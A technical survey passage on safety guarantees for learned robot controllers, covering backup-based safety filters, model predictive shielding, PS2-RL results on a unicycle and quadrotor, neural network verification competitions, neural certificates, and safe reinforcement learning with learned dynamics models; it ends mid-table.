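The drone's distance from the ceiling, $h = 3 - z$, does not work as a barrier function by itself. Thrust changes the speed only gradually, so this distance shrinks at the rate $v$ whatever the thrust is at that moment. By the time the inequality fails, no action available to the filter can repair it. The term $v^2/20$ solves this problem by reserving the braking distance, but a drone that can tilt and roll has no such simple braking distance. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, say the main difficulty of the approach is finding a barrier function that respects the limits of the motors.

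The high-order barrier function method differentiates the distance repeatedly until a control input appears. For the distance to the ceiling, thrust appears in the second derivative, and the commands that rotate the drone appear only in higher derivatives, so the resulting filter can reduce thrust but cannot tilt the drone away from the ceiling. The method alone also doesn't establish that the motors are strong enough.

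Checking a candidate is difficult because the inequality must hold at infinitely many states, and testing even a million of them leaves gaps. Sum-of-squares optimisation can cover all of them at once by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that it is never negative. This requires finding a suitable matrix, whose size grows quickly with the number of state dimensions. For a general polynomial of degree eight, the matrix has 35 rows in three dimensions and 1,001 in ten. Yun and colleagues note that the method also tends to certify regions much smaller than the largest possible one.

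### Simulating a way back to safety

Model predictive shielding, the method Bastani introduced, does not describe the whole region. The designer certifies only a small base region, such as a walking robot's states close to standing still, and supplies a backup policy that tries to reach it. While the robot runs, the program does the following at every step:

1. It simulates the learned policy's next action.
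2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the base region without leaving the safe states, the real robot takes the learned policy's action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts where the backup policy works. It takes a learned action only if the backup policy will still work afterwards, and a backup action moves it one step along a route that the program has already simulated, so there is always a way back. The designer need not prove anything about the learned policy, or about the backup policy outside the base region, so both can be neural networks.

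This works because the program checks one state at a time instead of all of them. The method needs an accurate, deterministic model, accurate perception and a certified base region. For the base region, Bastani uses a linear controller that holds the robot near a resting position, and verifies it with sum-of-squares methods, which require polynomial equations of motion. For robots without such equations, Bastani substitutes a local polynomial approximation and concedes that the theorem then no longer applies, although the approximation is very accurate.

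A backup barrier function uses the same simulation to adjust actions rather than to switch between two policies. Here $h(x)$ is the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup route, including the margin by which the route ends inside the base region. The barrier inequality then applies as before, and the backup policy's action always satisfies it.

### Why small regions make robots timid

A filter of this kind restricts the robot to states from which the backup policy can rescue it, so a weak backup policy means a small safe region. Suppose the drone's backup policy brakes at only 2 m/s². At a climbing speed of 2 m/s, the drone needs 1 metre to stop instead of 0.2 metres, so it can no longer climb at that speed above a height of 2 metres. If the backup policy also has to finish within one second, the drone can never climb faster than 2 m/s, even near the ground.

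Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow corridor with one recess in the wall. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy was to drive to the recess and wait. The robot followed its original plan on 55.3% of steps with model predictive shielding and 28.8% with a backup barrier function. With either filter, it stayed safe but kept retreating to the recess and never reached its goal.

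The cause was that each filter checked only whether the robot could still retreat if it gave up its plan almost at once. A third filter, gatekeeper, tries many times for switching to its backup policy, up to ten seconds ahead in this test, and lets the robot continue if any of them leads to safety. This allows for retreats that become possible only later. With gatekeeper, the robot followed its plan on 87.5% of steps and reached the goal. These are averages over only five trials, but Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts the original action in every state where model predictive shielding does. Gatekeeper is still limited by its backup policy.

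The remaining remedy is a better backup policy. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that starts with hand-made backup policies and trains another to enlarge the safe region, without any violations during training.

### PS2-RL

PS2-RL (Yun et al., June 2026) is the strongest answer so far to the complaint about scale. It trains two networks, one after the other.

The first phase trains a network to serve as the backup policy. A simulated run scores $\beta^N$ if the robot safely reaches the base region after $N$ steps, and zero if it breaks a safety rule or never arrives. With $\beta = 0.99$, the value used for the drone, arriving after 50 steps scores 0.61 and arriving after 100 steps scores 0.37. The network therefore learns to reach safety quickly and from as many states as possible. If it learns badly, the certified region shrinks, but the proof still holds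 because the filter relies only on routes it has simulated.

In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed while a second network, whose last layer is a backup barrier filter, learns the task. For the drone, the filter simulates two seconds of the backup policy and finds the action closest to the network's proposal that satisfies 110 inequalities: one for the ceiling at each of 101 simulated moments, one for arrival in the base region, and eight for the limits of the four controls. The training algorithm can calculate how a change in the network's output alters the filtered action, so the network learns which proposals still work well after filtering.

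Yun and colleagues prove that the filtered policy is safe whatever the second network has learned. They also prove that, with the filter in place, the network can still approximate any continuous policy that the filter would not change. If the backup policy is too weak, however, these policies may not include the best safe policy.

The proof needs exact, deterministic equations of motion, a certified base region, and a starting state from which the backup policy reaches that region in time. Starting inside the safe set is not enough, as the drone at 2.5 metres and 4 m/s shows. The filter must also run often enough, and check enough simulated moments, to rule out safety violations between runs and between the moments it checks.

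Adding dimensions to the state increases computation much less for a simulation than for a grid. Yun and colleagues estimate that the most computationally demanding part of the simulation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. Going from three to ten dimensions therefore multiplies that part by about 37, whereas a grid with 100 points per dimension grows by a factor of $10^{14}$.

### Results on the unicycle and the quadrotor

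Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL in two simulations. They made each reference path leave the safe set, so that a policy could not both follow the whole path and stay safe. They trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. The methods they compared with PS2-RL included SAC with a penalty of 1 or 1,000 for each unsafe step, the Lagrangian version of SAC, and CPO, the last two with their limit on safety violations set to zero.

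The unicycle, a simple vehicle model with three state dimensions, had to follow a wavy path that swings 2.5 metres to either side. It also had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane and within 60 degrees of straight ahead. Errors in both tables are root-mean-square values, averaged over the middle half of the ten training runs.

| Method | Sideways error | Speed error | Safe episodes | Worst training run |
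|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 m | 2.14 m/s | 1.8% | 0% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 m | 1.85 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 1.22 m/s | 30.0% | 0% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 4.44 m/s | 64.2% | 0% |
| CBF-RL, filter kept | 1.75 m | 3.71 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 0.48 m/s | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| PS2-RL, hand-made backup | 0.97 m | 0.43 m/s | 100% | 100% |
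| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 0.80 m/s | 100% | 100% |

Even a vehicle that followed the wave perfectly up to the edge of the lane would have a sideways error of about 0.35 metres, so PS2-RL's error of 0.53 metres leaves little room for improvement. Its speed error is higher because the reward penalises sideways errors far more than speed errors.

The learned backup policy could rescue the vehicle from 33% of the states in a test grid of about 4.9 million points, compared with 23% for the hand-made one. Given three seconds instead of one to reach the base region, a newly trained backup policy covered 98% of the largest possible region at one speed. Yun and colleagues could measure this coverage because reachability on a grid still works in three dimensions.

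The quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres while turning a full somersault, under a ceiling half a metre below the top of the loop. Its state has ten dimensions, with three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation.

| Method | Position error | Speed error | Safe episodes | Worst training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.00 m | 1.88 m/s | 47.3% | 0% |
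| SAC, high penalty | 1.14 m | 2.24 m/s | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.94 m | 4.30 m/s | 58.6% | 0% |
| CPO | 10.62 m | 11.55 m/s | 70.0% | 0% |
| CBF-RL, filter kept | 3.71 m | 5.27 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 m | 4.07 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-made backup | 1.34 m | 1.69 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.59 m | 0.78 m/s | 100% | 100% |

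PS2-RL followed the loop most closely and never touched the ceiling. Its filter took 0.6 of the 20 milliseconds available for each decision. When Yun and colleagues added a wall on each side, the number of inequalities rose from 110 to 312, but training took only 13% longer and every episode was still safe.

These results answer the complaint that proofs cannot scale to ten dimensions. They don't show how close PS2-RL comes to the largest safe region in ten dimensions, because grid methods cannot compute that region. The learned backup policy succeeded from 84% of a sample of states relevant to the loop, compared with 60% for the hand-made policy. The ten-dimensional model also simplifies the drone by assuming that it instantly reaches any commanded rotation rate, up to almost three turns per second. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware.

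High-penalty SAC competes with the methods that have safety proofs, although it has none itself. It scored 100% on the unicycle and 99.9% on the quadrotor, where its worst overshoot was 4 millimetres and it followed the loop better than CBF-RL, model predictive shielding and even PS2-RL with the hand-made backup. The safety scores alone don't show which methods have proofs. By the $3/n$ rule, a violation rate of up to 0.3% is still plausible for each SAC policy after 1,000 episodes without a violation, and that bound holds only under the tested conditions, whereas PS2-RL's theorem covers every start in the certified region and every later retraining of the task network, as long as the model is right. SAC also needed a large penalty. With a penalty of 1, it was safe in fewer than half of the episodes.

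A safety proof didn't always prevent violations in the tests, either. Model predictive shielding broke the lane limit in 2.2% of unicycle episodes despite Bastani's theorem. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between its two policies was the cause. They also chose starting states that PS2-RL's backup policy could handle, but the shield's own backup policy may not have been able to handle them all. CBF-RL's perfect scores don't guarantee safety either, because Yun and colleagues cut its filtered actions down to what the motors can deliver, which can undo the filter's correction.

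### Removing the filter after training

Yun and colleagues switched off the filter in their best quadrotor policy to test whether the task network had learned to be safe by itself. They also added the filter to a network that had trained without it.

| Quadrotor policy | Safe episodes | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the filter | 100% | 0.63 m/s |
| Trained with the filter, tested without it | 0% | 2.11 m/s |
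| Trained without the filter, tested with it | 100% | 1.12 m/s |

Without the filter, the drone crossed the ceiling in every one of 1,000 episodes, by half a metre on average. The network had not learned to avoid the ceiling, because the filter corrected its proposed actions without lowering the reward.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang and colleagues instead aim for a policy that doesn't need its filter. They also filter actions during training, but they subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the network proposes an action that needs correcting. They first tested this on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts.

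| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A robot trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, as in PS2-RL. When the filter was removed, the robot did worse than one that had never had a filter. The penalty removed most of this dependence. Training with the penalty alone worked about as well as training with both, until Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion. The success rate without a filter was then 91.7% for the combined training and 87.6% for the penalty alone.

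Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran it without a filter, because a filter needs an accurate estimate of the robot's state and a humanoid's sensors are noisy. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps, where a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled.

The two papers are compatible. The PS2-RL test shows that an operator who removes the filter may lose all of the safety along with the proof. The humanoid tests support a different claim, that a network can learn safer behavior that persists without a filter. No theorem covers that behavior. The theorem in *CBF-RL* concerns a point robot that controls its velocity directly and has its filter on, and even there it allows a small error that shrinks as the time step gets shorter. The humanoid tests are demonstrations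 with no measured failure rate. In the point-robot test, where the rates are known, switching off the filter raised failures from 1.0% to 7.3%.

An operator can train with the penalty and still keep the filter. A filter also lets the operator add rules after training. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) uses barrier functions to enforce limits on a humanoid's movements in real time, including limits that nobody had specified when the policy was trained.

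### How little the certified rules require

All of these methods handle complicated motion, but the rules they certify are simple. The quadrotor must stay below 3 metres, and the unicycle must stay within its lane and a range of headings. The humanoid's barrier functions measure its distance from the nearest obstacle (modelled as a cylinder) and the distance between its swinging foot and the next step, but none of them represents the rule that the robot should not fall over.

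The quadrotor's safety rule does not include the ground, so a flight that ended below ground level would count as safe. CPO's policies typically strayed more than ten metres from a loop three metres across, yet 70% of their episodes counted as safe. A designer can add a floor as another inequality, much as Yun and colleagues added the walls, but they had to design a new base region that satisfied all three limits and then retrain both networks.

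## Proving properties of the trained network itself

A filter keeps a robot safe only while the filter is running. The alternative is to train a policy and then prove that the finished network is safe without a filter. Unlike a filter's proof, this proof no longer applies once the network's weights change.

The single-step question is whether the output $N(x)$ of the network $N$ lies in a set $Y$ for every input $x$ in a set $X$. For example, a designer might ask whether a drone's network always commands less thrust than hovering needs when the drone is climbing within 20 centimetres of the ceiling. The closed-loop question involves the equations of motion as well as the network. For the drone, it is whether the drone stays safe for the next five seconds, wherever in a given set it starts, if the network picks a new action every tenth of a second.

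### Splitting cases and propagating bounds

Most of the networks that verification programs handle consist of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it is "on" when $z$ is positive and "off" otherwise. Suppose a tiny drone controller receives the distance $x$ by which the drone is below its target height, between −1 and 1 metre, and computes a throttle setting $y$ with two neurons:

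$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x+0.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x-0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Exact verification splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are on. Within each case the network is linear, so its exact range is easy to compute. With both neurons off, $y$ is 0. With only $h_1$ on, $y = x + 0.5$, which lies between 0 and 1. With both on, $y$ is 1. No input turns on $h_2$ alone, so the throttle always lies between 0 and 1. But $n$ neurons can produce up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

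Bound propagation avoids splitting into cases by passing a range of values through the network layer by layer. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1.5 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5, so $y$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This range is correct but loose, because it combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, although no single input produces both.

Linear bounds are tighter because they depend on $x$. Over the whole input range, $h_1 \le 0.75(x+1)$ and $h_2 \ge 0.75(x-0.5)$. When the program subtracts the second bound from the first, $x$ cancels and leaves $y \le 1.125$.

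| Method | Proven range of the throttle |
|---|---|
| Ranges | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Linear bounds | −0.125 to 1.125 |
| Splitting into cases | 0 to 1 |

Linear bounds can prove that the throttle never exceeds 1.2, but not that it never exceeds 1.05. Their failure in the second case does not show whether the network is safe. The best current programs therefore compute bounds first, split on a single neuron if the bounds are too loose, and repeat both steps for each half. In the example, splitting on $h_2$ alone is enough to prove $y \le 1$.

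A program can also split the input range. Cutting it into 20 pieces, each 0.1 metres wide, lowers the simple upper bound from 1.5 to 1.1. Splitting each of four inputs this finely would take $20^4 = 160{,}000$ pieces. Bensalem and colleagues describe this trade-off across the field, where some methods can handle only a limited number of neurons and others only a limited number of varying inputs.

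### Why the exact problem is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the single-step question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm answers it quickly in every case.

The proof idea is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, each clause lists three options, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the task is to choose true (1) or false (0) for every variable so that all clauses hold. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that turns such puzzles into networks with one neuron per clause and two per variable. For the clause above, a suitable neuron is

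$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2 - (1-x_3)\big),$$

which is positive only if the clause fails. Two more neurons per variable compute $\max(0,x) - \max(0,2x-1)$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, this is zero only at 0 and 1, so it rules out answers like "half true". The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

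This result concerns the worst case. Four verifiers in the competition solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers can prove about a single step

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition on the single-step question. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Nearly all of the 209 it did not solve involve networks that classify images or detect objects in them.

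| Benchmark | Parameters | Network inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu row shows how much the methods have improved. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three programs now solve every instance with a time limit of about two minutes per instance.

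The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but in some of its test instances only one pixel can vary. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a simple method could verify.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The judges counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second overall with no incorrect answers. On the transformer benchmark, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other program reported more than 123. That benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs because its designers removed most images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term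 goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding can also cause errors because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which a robot's processor does not provide.

### Errors that grow with every control step

To answer the closed-loop question, a program computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in after one control step, then uses this set as the starting point for the next step. The set may also include states the robot cannot reach, and this error carries over to later steps.

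Suppose a drone is up to 1 metre off its route, and at each step its network commands a correction of exactly half the error. The error shrinks to at most 0.5 metres after one step and about a millimetre after ten. A program that tracks only the range of each quantity computes an error between −1 and 1, a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore a new error between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its computed range extends to about 58 metres either way.

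Better programs track how the correction depends on the error, which removes most but not all of this growth. If each step makes the computed set 1% too wide, the set is about 1.6 times its correct width after 50 steps and about 145 times after 500.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four programs on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. The table shows six of the tasks.

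| Task | State dimensions | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 12 | 50 in 5 s | Two programs proved it |
| Airplane stays within limits | 12 | 20 in 2 s | Three programs found a violation |
| Rigid body avoids an unsafe orientation | 6 | 30 in 3 s | Three programs proved it |
| Double pendulum stays within limits | 4 | 20 in 1 s | Two programs proved it |
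| Cart balances a pole | 4 | 500 in 10 s | One program proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 in 40 s | No program settled it |

The quadrotor result goes well beyond the six or so dimensions that grid methods can handle, but it guarantees much less than a control-invariant set would. The proof covers five seconds of flight from a box that extends 0.4 metres and 0.4 m/s in each direction, with the drone level at the start. The program CROWN-Reach had to cut this box into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a box 100 times narrower in each direction.

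In the cart-pole task, the program CORA shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in all four dimensions, leaving 2.6% of the original volume. In the docking task, simulated flights were stable, but the set CORA computed grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The list of solved and unsolved tasks has barely changed since 2025.

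Details of the model can reverse a result. Three programs proved that a single pendulum meets its requirement when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the network as reacting continuously and found a violation.

### How these networks compare with those in robots

None of the networks in ARCH-COMP has more than a thousand neurons. Policies for walking robots are often about this size, commonly with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons. The robot's body is a bigger obstacle to verification than the size of its network. A humanoid with 23 joints has about 58 state dimensions (the angle and speed of each joint, plus 12 for the torso), and its equations of motion change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground.

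Robots that act on camera images use much larger networks. OpenVLA, a 2024 model that turns images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. It also runs in a closed loop, and closed-loop verification has so far worked only on the small networks in ARCH-COMP.

### Certificates that need only one step

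A certificate avoids the growth of errors over time. With a barrier function, for example, the verifier only has to prove that no single control step can take the robot out of the region where the function is positive. It proves this for a network that combines the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate. However, the proof must cover the whole region rather than just the area around one path.

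A neural certificate is a network trained to serve as such a function. Training and verification alternate:

1. A learning program trains the certificate, often together with the policy, on sampled states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks the conditions.
3. If it finds one, the learning program adds that state to its data and trains again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

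Verification matters because a trained certificate can be invalid. VNN-COMP includes 12 trained certificates for control tasks with two to six state dimensions, and the best verifiers proved six of them valid and six invalid. Some reinforcement learning methods use a learned certificate without verifying it, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists the validity of approximate certificates as an open problem.

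In another VNN-COMP benchmark, verifiers try to prove the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has a six-dimensional state. Two verifiers solved all 80 instances, and no other verifier proved any. To make verification easier, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply to this approximation.

For systems with random disturbances, the certificate is a supermartingale, a function $V$ whose expected value never rises. It must satisfy

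$$V(s) \ge 0 \text{ everywhere}, \qquad V(s) \ge 1 \text{ if } s \text{ is unsafe}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \le V(s) \text{ if } s \text{ is safe},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $V(s_0)$, for the same reason that an agent cannot exceed its risk budget under the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

For example, suppose a drone near a wall moves one metre away from it with probability 0.9 at each step and one metre closer with probability 0.1. At a distance of $n$ metres, $V = 9^{-n}$ meets all three conditions, since

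$$0.9 \times 9^{-(n+1)} + 0.1 \times 9^{-(n-1)} = 9^{-n}.$$

A drone that starts 3 metres away therefore has at most a 1 in 729 chance of touching the wall, however long it flies.

Real systems need a learned $V$, and the verifier has to bound an expected value at every point of a continuous region. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained controllers and certificates for four stochastic systems, each with at least a 95% chance of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. The conditions hold over the whole state space, but the method does not scale beyond five dimensions. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) says scalable methods are acutely needed and describes an alternative by Rickard and colleagues. They skip the exact check and use the training samples to derive a PAC guarantee. Their approach can handle systems without a known model,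 but the certificate's validity becomes a statistical claim.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

Designers can train a network to be easier to verify. Even networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for example, rewrites networks so that more of their neurons can switch between on and off, which makes proofs harder without changing any output.

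*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy on sets of states instead of single states. It builds on DDPG, a standard algorithm in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates their value. At each step, the program surrounds the measured state with a box of radius $\epsilon$, which contains every state the robot might be in if its sensors are off by up to $\epsilon$. It then propagates the box through the actor to get a set containing every action the actor could choose for those states. The robot executes the action at the centre of this set.

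The critic's training loss has one term for accuracy and one for the size of its output set:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c-y)^2 + \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\ln(\text{width of the output set}).$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the output set, $y$ the target value, and $\eta$ the weight on robustness. The actor's update similarly raises the estimated reward and shrinks the set of actions. With smaller sets, sensor errors change the robot's behaviour less, and the computed bounds loosen less at each control step.

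With this training, Wendl and colleagues could verify policies for sensor errors up to nine times larger than with ordinary reinforcement learning. ARCH-COMP includes a test of the same idea, in which a robot with four state dimensions must drive around an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The table shows how long each program took to produce a proof.

| Program | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
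|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |

Both policies have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so the difference comes from training, not size. This is good evidence that part of the complaint about scale concerns how people train networks. It does not show that the method works for a humanoid or a policy that takes camera images as input.

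Experience with image classifiers suggests that the gains have limits. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to be verifiable on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. When each colour value could change by up to 8 out of 255, α,β-CROWN could certify only about 35% of the images. The same networks classified about 57% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with more than 90% for ordinary networks. Across six networks trained to be verifiable, the verifier ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 checks, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

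### Robust behaviour can still be unsafe

Many single-step results concern robustness, meaning that a small change to the input does not change the output much. This is a narrower property than safety. A drone policy that outputs "fly north" for every input is perfectly robust, but the drone will hit any building in its path. A proof may also apply only near one input. For example, proving that a classifier gives the same answer for all slightly altered versions of one photograph does not cover other photographs. Bensalem and colleagues warn that analysing a network in isolation can miss risks that arise from its interaction with the rest of the system.

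Robustness becomes part of a safety argument when a closed-loop proof uses it. If a drone's position estimate is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres, and a proof shows that the drone avoids a building despite any error up to that size, then the drone will not hit the building during the period the proof covers. The 10-centimetre limit has to be established separately, for example by testing the sensor.

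Nobody can write down the set of all images that a drone's camera might receive near a building. Some VNN-COMP benchmarks therefore put an image generator in front of the network being verified. In one, the generator turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and the verifier checks whether the network recovers the right distance from the picture. This reduces thousands of pixels to five inputs, and the best verifiers solved 20 of 21 instances. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they don't cover a vehicle in fog if the generator can't produce fog.

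## Guarantees when the environment model is learned or wrong

Engineers often use reinforcement learning because they have no good model of the environment, but a safety proof needs one. The agent can build a model from data it collects by acting, but it takes its first actions before it has any data.

### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

Suppose a drone has two commands with unknown effects. In one possible world, command 1 is safe and command 2 causes a crash, and in another the effects are swapped. Before its first move, the drone has no data to tell the worlds apart, so any learning method must choose command 1 with the same probability $q$ in both. The drone then crashes with probability $1-q$ in the first world and $q$ in the second, so every method has at least a 50% chance of crashing in one of them.

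If the drone also has a third command, "stay on the ground", which the designer knows is safe, it can avoid every crash by using only that command, but it then learns nothing about the other two. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) notes that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee safety with high probability while its average reward approaches the best possible, even in problems with a single state. Prior knowledge is useful only if it provides a safe way to start and some connection between what the agent observes at the start and what would happen elsewhere.

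The argument assumes that a wrong command causes a crash at once. In many physical systems, harm builds gradually, so the agent can notice a mistake and correct it. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) presents a method for partly unknown systems that needs very recent measurements instead of a stabilising initial policy. According to the paper, zero violations would be impossible with measurements that fell short of this requirement.

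### Starting from a safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the designer knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, repeats this policy until it has enough data to plan. It then overestimates costs and rewards where data are scarce, and picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy used during training exceeds the budget, and the average shortfall in reward tends to zero.

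The drone can explore because the safe policy's expected cost is below the budget. With a budget of 25, a safe policy that costs 10 on average and an untried route that costs at most 100, the drone can take the untried route on one flight in six and still meet the budget on average. The guarantee covers only the expected cost, so it does not contradict the argument about the two commands.

The proof relies on very wide margins. For example, an MDP might have 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, with a budget of 6 and a safe policy whose cost is 1. For 95% confidence over a billion episodes, OptPess-LP would have to repeat the safe policy at least 630 million times before trying anything else.

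A company that already flies drones with a trusted controller can check the assumption of a known safe policy by averaging the safety cost of its past flights. If no safe policy is known, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the net excess over the safety budget below a fixed limit, however long training lasts.

### Smooth dynamics and Gaussian processes

For a robot, physics usually provides the connection between tried and untried actions, since similar actions in similar states tend to have similar results. Suppose a drone measures a downdraught that accelerates it downwards at 1 m/s², and the designer knows that this acceleration changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre. If the motors can counter 3 m/s², the drone can safely fly up to 4 metres further and measure again. But if the downdraught can change abruptly at the corner of a building, the first measurement gives no information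 about the next metre.

A function with a limit on how steeply it can change is called Lipschitz continuous. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, combine this assumption with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates its own error. The estimated error is small near past measurements and large far from them. The method requires the model to be well calibrated, which means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

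$$\|f(x,u) - \mu_n(x,u)\| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(x,u)$$

for every state $x$, every action $u$ and every number of measurements $n$. Here $f$ is the true next state, $\mu_n$ the prediction, $\sigma_n$ the estimated error and $\beta_n$ a safety factor.

The designer also supplies a policy that is stable near a resting point and a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If every step lowers it, the robot eventually comes to rest. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

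1. It finds the largest region in which the policy lowers the Lyapunov function at every step, even with the worst error that the model allows.
2. It drives the robot to the state and action with the most uncertain outcome, among those that keep the robot inside the region.
3. It adds the new measurement to the model and improves the policy.

The region grows as the errors shrink. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot never leaves the set of states from which its current policy can bring it back to rest.

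Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. The safe region grew over 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. But they set $\beta_n$ to 2 because the value in the theorem was too cautious, so the error bound held for each state separately rather than for all states at once. The program also checks the region on a grid, which limits it to systems with few dimensions.

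A user can test calibration by holding back some measurements and counting how many fall within the predicted error bounds. This works only in states the robot has visited, but the theorem also relies on the bounds in states it hasn't. Similarly, the steepest slope in the data is only a lower limit on the true function's steepest slope. Zhao and colleagues call Lipschitz continuity hard to verify in practice. They add that old measurements can make a Gaussian process's predictions inaccurate if the system changes, as when a motor wears out.

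### A Gaussian process shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies the idea to model predictive shielding. Before each action, the program computes an ellipsoid of likely states for each simulated step, instead of simulating a single path back to safety. The robot takes the action only if every ellipsoid stays within the safe states and the last one lies inside a control-invariant set. If each check has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most 10%.

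The designer must supply the backup policy and the control-invariant set, which requires considerable knowledge of dynamics that are assumed to be unknown. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall derived the backup policy from the simulator's dynamics.

The table shows four of the ten test environments. Each entry gives the average return, then the share of safe episodes at the end of training. Model predictive shielding had an exact model and ran without noise or disturbances.

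| Task | Gaussian process shield | Model predictive shielding | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91; 100% | 85; 100% | −30; 99.5% | 73; 88% |
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 31; 100% | 43; 100% | 152; 98% | 171; 81% |
| Second obstacle course | 23; 100% | −2; 100% | 15; 94% | 34; 0% |
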